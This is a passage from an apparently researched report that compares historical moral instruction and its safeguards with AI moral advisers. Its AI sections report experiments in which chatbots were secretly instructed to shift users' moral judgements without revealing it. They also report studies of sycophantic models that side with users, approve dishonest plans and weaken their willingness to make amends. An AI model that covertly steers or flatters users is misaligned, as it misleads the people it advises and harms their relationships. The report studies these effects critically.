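The Legion of Christ is a religious order that Marcial Maciel founded in Mexico in 1941. Its own report in 2019 found that 33 of its priests had sexually abused 175 minors, and that Maciel had abused at least 60 of them. For decades its members promised never to criticize their superiors and to report anyone who did. A group of former members complained to the Vatican in 1998, but the Vatican did not discipline Maciel until 2006.

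No law required anyone to join the Legion, but many of the victims were boys whose parents had sent them to its seminaries, and a boy living far from home could not easily leave. Adults who left risked losing their friends, their work and what they believed was a calling from God.

The table compares this case with the others.

| Case | Legal force | Secrecy | Could people leave? | Who heard complaints? |
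|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indulgences | No duty to buy | The archbishop's debt | They could refuse to buy | The archbishop who was profiting |
| Solicitation | Annual confession was compulsory | Yes | They needed permission to confess elsewhere | Church courts |
| Inquisition | Yes | Accusers' names | No | The inquisitors |
| Cultural Revolution | Mobs that the state protected | No | No | Nobody, in practice |
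| Nazi schools | Yes | No | Only by emigrating | Nazi officials |
| Legion of Christ | No | Yes | Adults could, at a high personal cost | Superiors, then the Vatican |

Abuse occurred without legal force in the first and last cases, and without secrecy in China and Germany. This report covers only centralized instructors, so comparing the six cases cannot show that centralization caused the abuse. A private tutor can also exploit a pupil, but centralization increased the number of people one decision could harm and gave a church or party a reputation to protect.

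In every case, people had to take their complaints to the instructor's own organization or to officials who supported it. This lack of outside review may have mattered more than any other condition. The evidence is only suggestive, because abuses that outsiders stopped early are less likely to have become famous, though outside review that works should also attract less attention.

### The Church's own safeguards

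The Church knew that confessors could abuse their position. Arruñada (2004), in *Catholic Confession of Sins as Third-Party Moral Enforcement*, lists dangers including sexual access, pressure over inheritances and the promotion of a priest's own ideology. He also describes safeguards, such as training priests to ask about sins without teaching penitents new ones. The Church adopted most of its safeguards around 1215 and again around the Council of Trent (1545–63), when heresy and then Protestantism threatened its position.

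The seal of confession, the priest's duty of secrecy, made it safer for people to admit things that could ruin them. But it did not protect them from the priest himself, and because confession was private, anyone he abused there had no witnesses.

Confessional boxes were meant to deal with that danger by putting a screen between priest and penitent. They came into use in the middle of the sixteenth century, and in 1614 Rome ordered every church to have them. Many priests resisted, and as late as 1781 the Spanish Inquisition had to forbid them to use handkerchiefs, fans, kitchen sieves and the like as substitutes when hearing women's confessions. A box made it harder for a priest to touch a penitent during confession, but it could not stop him from speaking to her or arranging to meet her later. According to a Church Times review, John Cornwell's history of confession describes catastrophic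 sexual advances in the confessional after Pope Pius X, in the early twentieth century, lowered the age at which children confessed.

The Council of Trent also founded seminaries to train priests, and Arruñada argues that rival religious orders had already improved standards by competing with ignorant parish clergy. Better training probably improved the advice penitents received, but it did not prevent abuse. Friars and other members of religious orders account for 2,794 of the 3,775 solicitation cases in the registers, or 74%. This is partly because they were more popular as confessors and because parish priests, who were often better off, had other opportunities. Even so, competition gave penitents a choice of confessors but no way to know which were dangerous.

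Haliczer (1996), in *Sexuality in the confessional*, argues from the Inquisition's trial records that the reforms made matters worse. The Church gave confession greater importance to reassert its control over morals, and he thinks this helped foster solicitation. More frequent confession would have created more opportunities for it. However, the Inquisition began looking for offenders at about the same time, so some of the apparent increase may come from better records.

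The Council of Trent had more success with indulgences. Its decree of 1563, *The Twenty-Fifth Session*, kept indulgences but abolished "all evil gains" from them, and in 1567 Pope Pius V cancelled those that involved fees. But Spain's kings later obtained papal permission to keep raising money from an indulgence called the Cruzada, and did so for centuries. The ban removed preachers' financial incentive to promote indulgences in most of Europe, but not where a powerful government shared the income.

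Leaving a confessor, or confession altogether, was the safeguard that depended least on the clergy, but for a long time it was hard to use. Theologians argued that a woman whose parish priest was known for solicitation could confess to someone else. One Spanish authority replied that she still needed that priest's permission, and that if he refused she should pray for strength and confess to him anyway. In practice many people had more freedom, and O'Banion's *The Sacrament of Penance and Religious Life in Golden Age Spain* describes lay people who found ways around the rules. By the 1960s, American Catholics could stop confessing without any legal or social penalty, and great numbers did. The historian James O'Toole, whose book the Church Times reviewed, connects this with the pope's 1968 ban on artificial contraception, after which many decided to make up their own minds. People who left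 were protected from bad confessors but also lost whatever good advice they might have received.

### Pierce and Barnette

American courts were a safeguard outside the schools' control. In 1922 Oregon's voters, encouraged by the Ku Klux Klan, approved a law requiring nearly all children aged eight to sixteen to attend public schools. A private military academy and an order of nuns that ran private schools sued. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. It held that parents have a right to direct their children's upbringing, and that "the child is not the mere creature of the State". In 1923 the Court had also struck down bans on teaching foreign languages to young children, including Ohio's ban on German.

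*Pierce* stopped states from giving their own schools a monopoly, so a family that objected to the official teaching could go elsewhere. But it helped only families who could afford an alternative or find a free one. It also gave the choice to parents, not children, so a private school could still teach a child something false or cruel. The Court let states inspect all schools and require lessons that are "plainly essential to good citizenship", which leaves governments a good deal of control over what private schools teach.

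Families who stayed in public schools needed a different kind of protection. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that saluting a flag is idolatry. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a Pennsylvania school district could expel two Witness children for refusing. Mobs attacked Witnesses in many towns over the following months. West Virginia then made the salute compulsory, treated expelled children as truants and threatened their parents with fines and jail.

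In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court reversed itself by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or force citizens to profess it. Schools could still teach patriotism, and other pupils could still stare at a child who stayed seated. *Barnette* therefore bars schools from forcing pupils to profess a belief, but it does not prevent indoctrination, because a pupil who never has to recite anything may still hear only one side.

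The earlier ruling shows that independent judges can share the prejudices of their time. The Court corrected the mistake within three years, after three justices changed their minds and two new ones joined. The correction depended on the government obeying the courts. German judges gave pupils and teachers no comparable protection after 1933.

### The Beutelsbach Consensus

West Germany tried to limit indoctrination inside the lesson itself. In the 1970s its educators disagreed bitterly about how to teach politics, and parents suspected teachers of promoting their own opinions. In 1976 the civic education agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg invited the opposing sides to a conference in the town of Beutelsbach. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, explains that they did not agree on what civics should achieve, but three principles for teaching it won general acceptance:

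- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils, by any means, in a way that keeps them from forming an independent judgement.
- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics.
- Pupils must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence the situation in line with those interests.

Wehling's conference minutes, *Konsens à la Beutelsbach* (1977), first set out the principles and described them as a minimal consensus. Some educators later worried that the third principle encouraged selfishness. Reinhardt reports that a newer version, which also asks pupils to consider other people's interests and their responsibility to society, has come to replace it.

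The principles allow teachers to express their own views. Reinhardt, who trained civics teachers, recommends that a teacher whose pupils already disagree should mainly moderate, and set firm rules if they become aggressive. If they all agree, the teacher should introduce other points of view. If they are bored, she may provoke them by defending an opinion, even one she does not hold, as long as she explains afterwards what she was doing. This is a demanding skill. Parents who hear only about the provocation may think the teacher is indoctrinating their children, and classroom research has found that many teachers struggle with open conflict, especially when teaching outside their own subject.

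The consensus gives pupils and parents a public standard for criticizing a lesson or textbook, which Condorcet and Mill would probably have welcomed. Teachers in the former East Germany also accepted it after reunification. But its wide acceptance among teachers does not show that pupils think more independently.

The second principle also depends on someone deciding what is controversial. Climate change is a difficult case because some politicians dispute what nearly all climate scientists accept. Presenting the science as an open question misleads pupils, but refusing to discuss the political dispute leaves out something they will meet as voters. The reasonable solution is to teach the causes of warming as established and the choice of policies as disputed, though not every subject can be divided so clearly.

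An error that nearly everyone shares is harder to deal with, because teachers have no visible controversy to present. A teacher following the second principle in 1850 would have had to discuss slavery, but probably not the laws against sex between men.

The consensus also could do little to stop a new regime from taking control of the schools. It restrains teachers who want to keep their colleagues' respect or whose employers support it. The 1919 constitution's instruction to respect those who thought differently had greater legal authority, but it stopped protecting pupils once the government could dismiss any teacher who followed it.

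## How AI advisers fit moral advice to the person

The Beutelsbach principles are easier to enforce in a classroom than with an AI adviser, because a whole class hears the same lesson. If a teacher presents only one side, a pupil can complain and classmates can confirm the complaint. An AI adviser talks to each user separately, so it may give two people opposite answers to the same question without either knowing. How much this matters depends on which parts of its advice the adviser fits to the person.

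### Three meanings of personalization

Suppose Maria discovers that her sister's husband has been hiding large debts, and she asks an AI adviser whether to tell her sister.

The adviser might tell everyone in Maria's position to speak up but adapt the argument to the person. It would give a churchgoer religious reasons for honesty and an accountant an estimate of next year's interest. Luther similarly let pastors stress different commandments to merchants and to children.

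The adviser might instead adapt the standard and judge the case by the user's own values. If Maria believes that outsiders should never interfere in a marriage, it would tell her to keep quiet, while a user who puts honesty first would get the opposite advice. Catholic confessors could not go this far, because probabilism let penitents choose only among opinions that respected authors had defended.

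Or the adviser might remember from earlier conversations that Maria's sister stopped speaking to her for six months after Maria's last remark about the marriage, and that the couple are about to buy a house. These facts affect what Maria should do under almost any moral standard.

If an adviser adapts only its arguments to each user and its conclusion is wrong, everyone receives the same wrong conclusion, and they may be slow to notice because each heard different reasons. If it adapts its moral standard, users make different mistakes, mostly the ones they would have made anyway. Remembering conversations makes its advice better informed, but also gives the company that stores them some of the power a confessor had over his penitents.

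### Two trials from April 2026

Two trials from April 2026 found that AI advice can change people's moral judgements, so personalizing that advice may matter. Lyu and colleagues built two advisers from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other from what would do the most good overall.

The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two advisers, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again. Two weeks after that they judged all 20 once more, alone.

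In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does a great deal of good, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other half a similar act achieves less, and both approaches reject it. Let i be the share of the conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and c the share of the others. The method then gives two scores:

- Outcome-based inclination: U = c − i
- Rule-based inclination: D = i / (1 − U)

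Someone who rejects the harm in six of the ten conflicting dilemmas and nine of the ten others has a U of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The scores can change independently, so a person can come to care more about outcomes without caring less about rules.

Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based adviser scored 0.90 SD higher on the rule-based inclination than people who had talked to the outcome-based adviser. The outcome-based adviser's group scored 0.98 SD higher on the outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 SD, respectively.

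These effects are large, more than twice the effect of China's new textbooks on trust in officials. But the Chinese students answered general questions long after their lessons, whereas Lyu and colleagues asked people about the same dilemmas they had discussed. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the advisers' arguments, but the trial does not establish this, because participants may have remembered what they decided in each case without adopting the theory behind it. About a fifth of the people recruited also dropped out before the end.

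A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without an adviser. Compared with that group, the rule-based adviser raised the rule-based inclination by 0.77 standard deviations, and the outcome-based adviser raised the outcome-based inclination by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the advisers had not discussed, including freer access to abortion, gun restrictions, compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination.

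Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based adviser made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies by strengthening their rule-based inclination. They suggest that people who focus on rules hesitate to approve any change that might break one. The outcome-based adviser had no comparable effect. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers randomly assigned the advisers but not the inclinations. People who are generally wary of change might reject both harmful acts and new policies.

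Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for their study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler.

For four of the acts, participants then spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for a lower rating if theirs was above 5 and a higher one if theirs was below 5. For the other four, they discussed a neutral subject with a second chatbot, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated all eight again about two weeks later.

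| What the chatbot did | First rating | After five minutes | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed a neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant. Views about how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

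Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the manipulation, but that does not follow, since people can like someone they know is arguing for a position.

A more serious problem is regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from day to day. Someone who usually rates an act 7 may rate it 8 on a bad day, and will then probably rate it lower next time without any persuasion. The chatbot always argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, which are the directions they tend to drift anyway. This drift cannot be seen in the bottom row of the table, because the falls in high ratings and the rises in low ones largely cancel out.

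Teng and colleagues analyzed high and low ratings separately and found that neither changed significantly after five minutes of neutral chat, so the chatbot's immediate effect looks real. But by the two-week follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen significantly. Teng and colleagues do not compare how far ratings fell in each condition between the first rating and the follow-up, so it is unclear how much of the chatbot's effect lasted.

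The advisers in both trials consistently favoured one theory or direction, which most commercial AI systems are not designed to do. The trials are therefore better evidence of what a company or government could do with an adviser than of what ordinary advice does now. They are also relevant to premise H4, that AI advisers resemble past instruction in whatever made it work. The participants changed their answers without classmates, examinations or years of lessons. Those features of schooling may matter more for making a belief last than for changing it.

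### Does tailoring make advice more persuasive?

Neither trial shows whether fitting the argument to the person made a difference, because neither compared tailored advice with the same advice untailored. The largest test of tailoring comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and had AI models try to change their minds on 707 political issues. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

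They personalized the conversation in three ways. They told the model what the person already thought and why, they trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and political party, and they used a second model to pick the draft reply most likely to persuade that person. The table shows how much personalization and several other changes added to persuasion.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
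|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to offer facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading a message it had written | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |

A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, so personalization added only about a twentieth to that. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and found that it did worse than the simple instruction. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. About two-fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month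 later.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives tailoring more credit, calling its role decisive. It cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that tailoring raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn a 50% chance of persuading someone into 64%. But the experiment compared GPT-4, which had personal information, with human debaters who had none, so the figure combines the effect of the information with any other advantage GPT-4 had over people.

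*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models persuade better than people overall, and called for more systematic tests of personalization. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that messages that fit a person's character or values sometimes persuade better than generic ones, but that large studies find tailoring adds little to a good generic prompt.

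The estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues deserves the most weight because their study was very large and isolated the effect of personalization. But the conversations in it lasted about nine minutes and were about public policy. An adviser that had advised Maria for a year might have learned which kinds of argument usually change her mind. Her family details are also part of her question, so advice that ignored them would be worse even if it were no less persuasive.

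If the estimate holds for moral questions too, an adviser could change people's minds while knowing very little about them. Giving everyone the same well-supported argument would work nearly as well as tailoring it to each person. AI persuasion would then be more like a catechism, which teaches everyone the same answers, than like confession, in which a priest responds to what one person has done.

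### Sycophancy in personal disputes

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a cruder way of fitting advice to a person, in which the adviser changes its verdict rather than its argument or standard. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday AI use, lists several forms that earlier researchers measured. A model may agree with users' stated opinions, abandon a correct answer under pressure, praise work more highly when users say it is theirs, or accept their account of a social situation. The last form matters most in moral advice, because the adviser usually hears only one side.

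Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in all of them, but the models took the poster's side in 51%. Across several kinds of question, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also approved of some dishonest plans, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

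People usually describe their own conduct as favourably as they can, so a Reddit vote against a poster is reasonably good evidence that the poster was at fault, even though the voters are an imperfect moral standard and also heard only one side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read a reply to an imaginary dispute. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from the rest, in points on a seven-point scale.

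| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary dispute, with a warm or a mechanical tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imaginary dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source of the reply significantly changed these effects. Participants also rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain these effects.

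In the imaginary disputes, the people who were not flattered read a reply that agreed they were in the wrong, so the differences combine the harm done by flattery with the good done by criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared sycophantic advisers with a neutral one that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic adviser did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so their results may both be right, but some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found probably comes from the lack of criticism.

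Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned adviser every other day. Users of the sycophantic adviser were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. These users also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

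In one study, users of a sycophantic AI adviser felt that it understood them better over the weeks, even though the researchers erased the chat history after every conversation. An adviser can therefore seem to know people well without remembering past conversations with them.

Warning users about sycophantic advisers seems to help very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people, tested three labels on an adviser for personal conflicts. One said the adviser was an AI, another said it was sycophantic, and the third also described the effects of sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the adviser but did not make them meaningfully less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

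### Flattering advisers and lenient confessors

Ibrahim and colleagues came close to testing Pascal's view that most penitents prefer a lenient confessor, using AI advisers instead of priests. They had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging adviser, unlabeled and in random order, and then asked which one they would like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic adviser, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging adviser more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

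Pascal's view of human nature therefore seems right for a small majority. The other 45% fit the more hopeful possibility that some penitents look for a confessor who takes them seriously.

Arruñada, whose research on confession appears earlier, compares the Church with AI in *Towards AI-Assisted Morality* (2025), an essay for the news outlet The Objective. He argues that people have long handed part of their moral life over to specialists, which can comfort them but weaken their judgement. Developers could train an AI in strict, lenient or probabilist doctrine, and users could pick a Kantian or a utilitarian adviser to suit their taste. He fears that people will choose advisers that never make them uncomfortable, and will then mistake disagreement for immorality.

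Sycophantic AI advisers resemble lenient confessors but differ from them in several ways. A penitent came to confession to admit a sin, whereas people often ask an AI adviser whether they did anything wrong. Even a lenient priest could tell a merchant to repay the customers he had cheated, while a sycophantic AI adviser makes people less willing to put things right.

Even a laxist confessor needed some author or argument to support his advice. A sycophantic model needs neither, so it could tell Maria that she was right to speak up and then tell her sister that Maria should have kept quiet. A parish priest who heard both women's confessions would have noticed the contradiction.

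Penitents who wanted leniency generally knew they were seeking it, whereas users may believe that a sycophantic adviser is impartial. Cheng and colleagues found that such an adviser had more influence on people who considered it objective. Another difference is that Pascal's Jesuits were lenient on purpose, while an AI company may produce a sycophantic model unintentionally, because it trains its models partly on users' ratings and users rate flattery highly.

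### Advisers trained on a person's own record

Some philosophers want to personalize advice more thoroughly, to help people live by their values instead of flattering them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes an adviser called iSAGE, which nobody has yet built. It would be a language model trained on material the user selects, such as private reflections, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and records of past decisions.

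When the user asked for advice, iSAGE would reply that someone who had made these choices probably values some things above others, and would therefore be likely to choose a particular option. It would explain its reasoning and state how confident it was. The user could reject the description, but would have to think about why it was wrong.

Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE detects that she is visiting home less often and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also points out that over the past year, career and success have come to matter more to her than family. Alex can then decide whether that is the person she wants to become.

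The proposal rests on Giubilini and colleagues' argument that people often discover their values by looking at what they have done, and that their choices also change those values. An adviser that always relied on a single list of Alex's values would soon be out of date. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that an environmentalist who learns how far she has fallen short of her ideals might give up on them, that an adviser may neglect whatever it cannot measure, and that its predictions about a person could become self-fulfilling.

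Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that an earlier kind of adviser, which applies values the user has chosen, helps only people whose values are already right. Most people think their own morals are better than other people's, so they may feel that the moral work is finished once they have entered their values.

The same objection applies to iSAGE, despite its attention to change. An accurate record of a slaveholder's choices in 1850 would have shown that he put his property above the freedom of the people he owned. The adviser might have noticed that this conflicted with the Golden Rule, which he also claimed to follow. That would have been useful, but the slaveholder could have resolved the conflict by giving up the Golden Rule.

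Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes a further difficulty, the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a user wants to be a vegetarian but has lapsed. A host offers her meat, and her AI adviser reminds her of her goal. She replies that she no longer values being vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse because the meat smells good.

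An adviser that insists on a user's old values prevents her from growing, while one that accepts whatever she says now becomes a sycophant. Lang proposes that the adviser and user reason together, with the adviser able to challenge her but not overrule her. It would ask what had changed, and would ask for better reasons for a sudden and dramatic reversal than for a small one.

This works fairly well for the vegetarian, but less well for another of Lang's examples, Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong. Lang recognizes that an inclination a person does not yet endorse, like Huck's, may be the beginning of better values. But under Lang's rule, the adviser would ask Huck to justify an abrupt break with everything he professed, which Huck could not do. A demand for consistency is hardest on people who are starting to reject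 a mistaken morality and cannot yet explain why.

Lang reasonably objects that few people would adopt an adviser with fixed principles unless they already shared its values. Such an adviser would also keep defending the same doctrine however much its user's thinking developed.

A personalized adviser could still do a lot of good, since many people fail to meet their own standards. But it would mainly help people act on beliefs they already have, so it would do little to fulfill H5, the hope that AI advisers will spread accurate moral beliefs through whole populations.

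### Advisers that ask questions

Landes and colleagues prefer advisers that make people think. They distinguish authority machines, which tell users what to do, from inspiration machines, which help them work it out. In their analogy, two friends are deciding whether to go for a walk. One can tell the other that it is raining, or he can point to the window so that she sees the rain for herself. Her belief depends on trusting him only if he tells her.

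An authority machine might tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza, or explain a moral principle and let the diner apply it. Grammar alone does not distinguish the two, because "Are you sure you want steak?" can be an instruction, and a blunt claim can make people think if they treat it as something to examine. The adviser also has to seem worth listening to without seeming infallible, which is difficult.

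Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, explains why a good question can change people's minds without taking the decision away from them. In his example, a person believes that knowledge is true belief with a good justification. Someone then asks about a man who looks at a stopped clock at noon, when its hands happen to point to twelve. The man's belief about the time is true and justified, yet most people conclude that he does not know the time. They give up their old definition because of their own judgement about the case, regardless of who asked the question.

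Koralus argues that people aim for judgements that would survive a suitable range of further questions. He wants AI systems to behave like a philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the central questions but accepts that their answers may differ. He also wants these conversations to have very strong privacy, so that people do not censor their own thoughts.

He acknowledges that a sophist, who only wants to win the argument, can look like a philosopher. The Hong Kong trial illustrates this danger. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to present itself as a neutral ethics coach, raise considerations through questions and comparisons, end each turn with a question, and never reveal which way it was steering. An observer might well have taken it for an inspiration machine.

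An adviser's questions protect users only if they challenge every answer, including the one its makers prefer. Lang doubts that any adviser can be completely open, because something has to determine which questions it asks. Koralus would draw the questions from communities of inquiry that the user chooses to join. This would keep one company from setting everyone's questions, but a planter in 1850 could have joined a community that never asked about slavery.

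People may also not want to be questioned. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred the sycophantic adviser even after trying one that challenged them. A school can require pupils to face hard questions, but a company has less reason to put such questions to users who can leave.

### Accepting a moral claim and understanding it

The case for questioning advisers depends on what is wrong with simply accepting good moral advice. People often defer to experts about medicine and history. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose argument Landes and colleagues summarize, accepts that people can learn from an authority that an act is wrong. But she thinks they cannot come to understand why it is wrong through deference, because they have to make that connection for themselves.

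Understanding the reasons for advice is useful because it carries over to new cases. If Maria tells her sister about the debts only because an adviser told her to, she may be no better prepared when a colleague asks her to hide a mistake from a client. If she understands that her sister is about to make a large decision based on false information, she can see that the client may be in the same position. She can also explain her decision to her brother-in-law, who will want a better reason than that an AI recommended it.

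Landes and colleagues add two other objections to deference. One is that good character takes practice. A person who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend says it is right may not care about animals any more than before. The other comes from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that everyone has a duty to do a share of the community's moral thinking. People who always defer free-ride on others' efforts, and if everyone defers, nobody will be ready to notice when the authority is wrong.

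The philosopher David Enoch has defended moral deference. Suppose someone has supported several wars and later concluded that each was unjust, while a friend saw this from the start. Another war is now approaching, and the two disagree again. Enoch argues that the person should defer to the friend, because doing so lowers the risk of wronging others. He accepts that something may be missing when people defer, but thinks it would be self-indulgent to expose others to a greater risk in order to reach one's own conclusion.

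This argument is persuasive when a decision cannot wait and other people will suffer from a mistake. Hills is concerned with what makes someone a good moral thinker, which is less urgent to the victims of an unjust war than their other concerns.

Landes and colleagues would reply that people who defer are no better off when the adviser is unavailable. Invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose a person judges correctly 60% of the time alone and an adviser is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that practice with a questioning adviser would raise the person's own judgement to 75%. If someone who defers can consult the adviser on a share q of all decisions, they will be right with probability

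0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

This is more than 75% whenever q is above one half. Most people carry a phone everywhere, so at first sight deference wins easily.

But q counts only decisions about which a person thinks to ask for advice. Most slaveholders did not regularly ask anyone whether they should keep owning people. Someone who understands why certain acts are wrong is more likely to notice a moral question, so q may be much lower than the availability of phones suggests.

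Deference also requires good evidence that the adviser is reliable. In Enoch's example, the person has that evidence because they eventually saw for themselves that the friend had been right about earlier wars. A user of a sycophantic adviser could easily misjudge its record, since an adviser that always agrees with people will seem to them nearly always right.

An experiment based on Lyu and colleagues' design, with only small changes, could help settle how much understanding people gain from each kind of adviser. Researchers could randomly assign people to an adviser that gives verdicts or to one that asks questions, then take the advisers away and test everyone on new dilemmas.

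## How many people AI advisers reach and who controls them

Most trials of AI advice involve a few hundred or a few thousand people, while ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users. An effect too small to notice in one conversation could therefore matter a great deal to a society. How much it matters depends on how many people consult AI advisers, how often and for how long they do so, how few organizations decide what the advisers say, and how fast those organizations can change it.

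Past instructors seldom combined all four. The medieval Church reached nearly everyone in western Europe, but most people confessed only about once a year. China's education ministry could rewrite a course for the whole country, but the new textbooks took six years to reach every province.

### Users and people who ask for advice

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. ChatGPT had 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* ("ChatGPT Has Over 1.2 Billion Weekly Users and Over 100 Million Paying Users"). These figures may overstate the number of people. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers counted log-ins and, for visitors who did not log in, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could be counted twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Rijo's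 *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Surveys are better at showing what people use AI for. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report their May poll of American adults on the use of language models. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey on emotional support, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers politics. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest study of young people, a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

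| Who | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Used a language model in the past week | 65% |
| US adults | Used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| US adults under 30 | Used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 20% |
| US adults | Used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Asked AI for advice | 68% |
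| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The gap between 20% and 68% probably comes more from the questions asked than from the people surveyed. "Advice" can include which phone to buy, whereas Pew asked about emotional support. Neither survey measured the share of people who ask what they morally ought to do, which is probably somewhere in between. Gallup also surveyed people online, so it missed young people without internet access.

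Only 20% of the young people Gallup surveyed in the United States, Canada and the UK use AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that adoption and trust varied widely across the 37 countries in a separate Gallup survey.

People who use AI do not always trust it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young American adults turn to chatbots for support more than older adults do, yet are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Among the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers and 22% said they had felt manipulated. A sceptical user can still be influenced, but these answers make it harder to assume that people simply believe what an AI adviser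 tells them.

### Hours of contact

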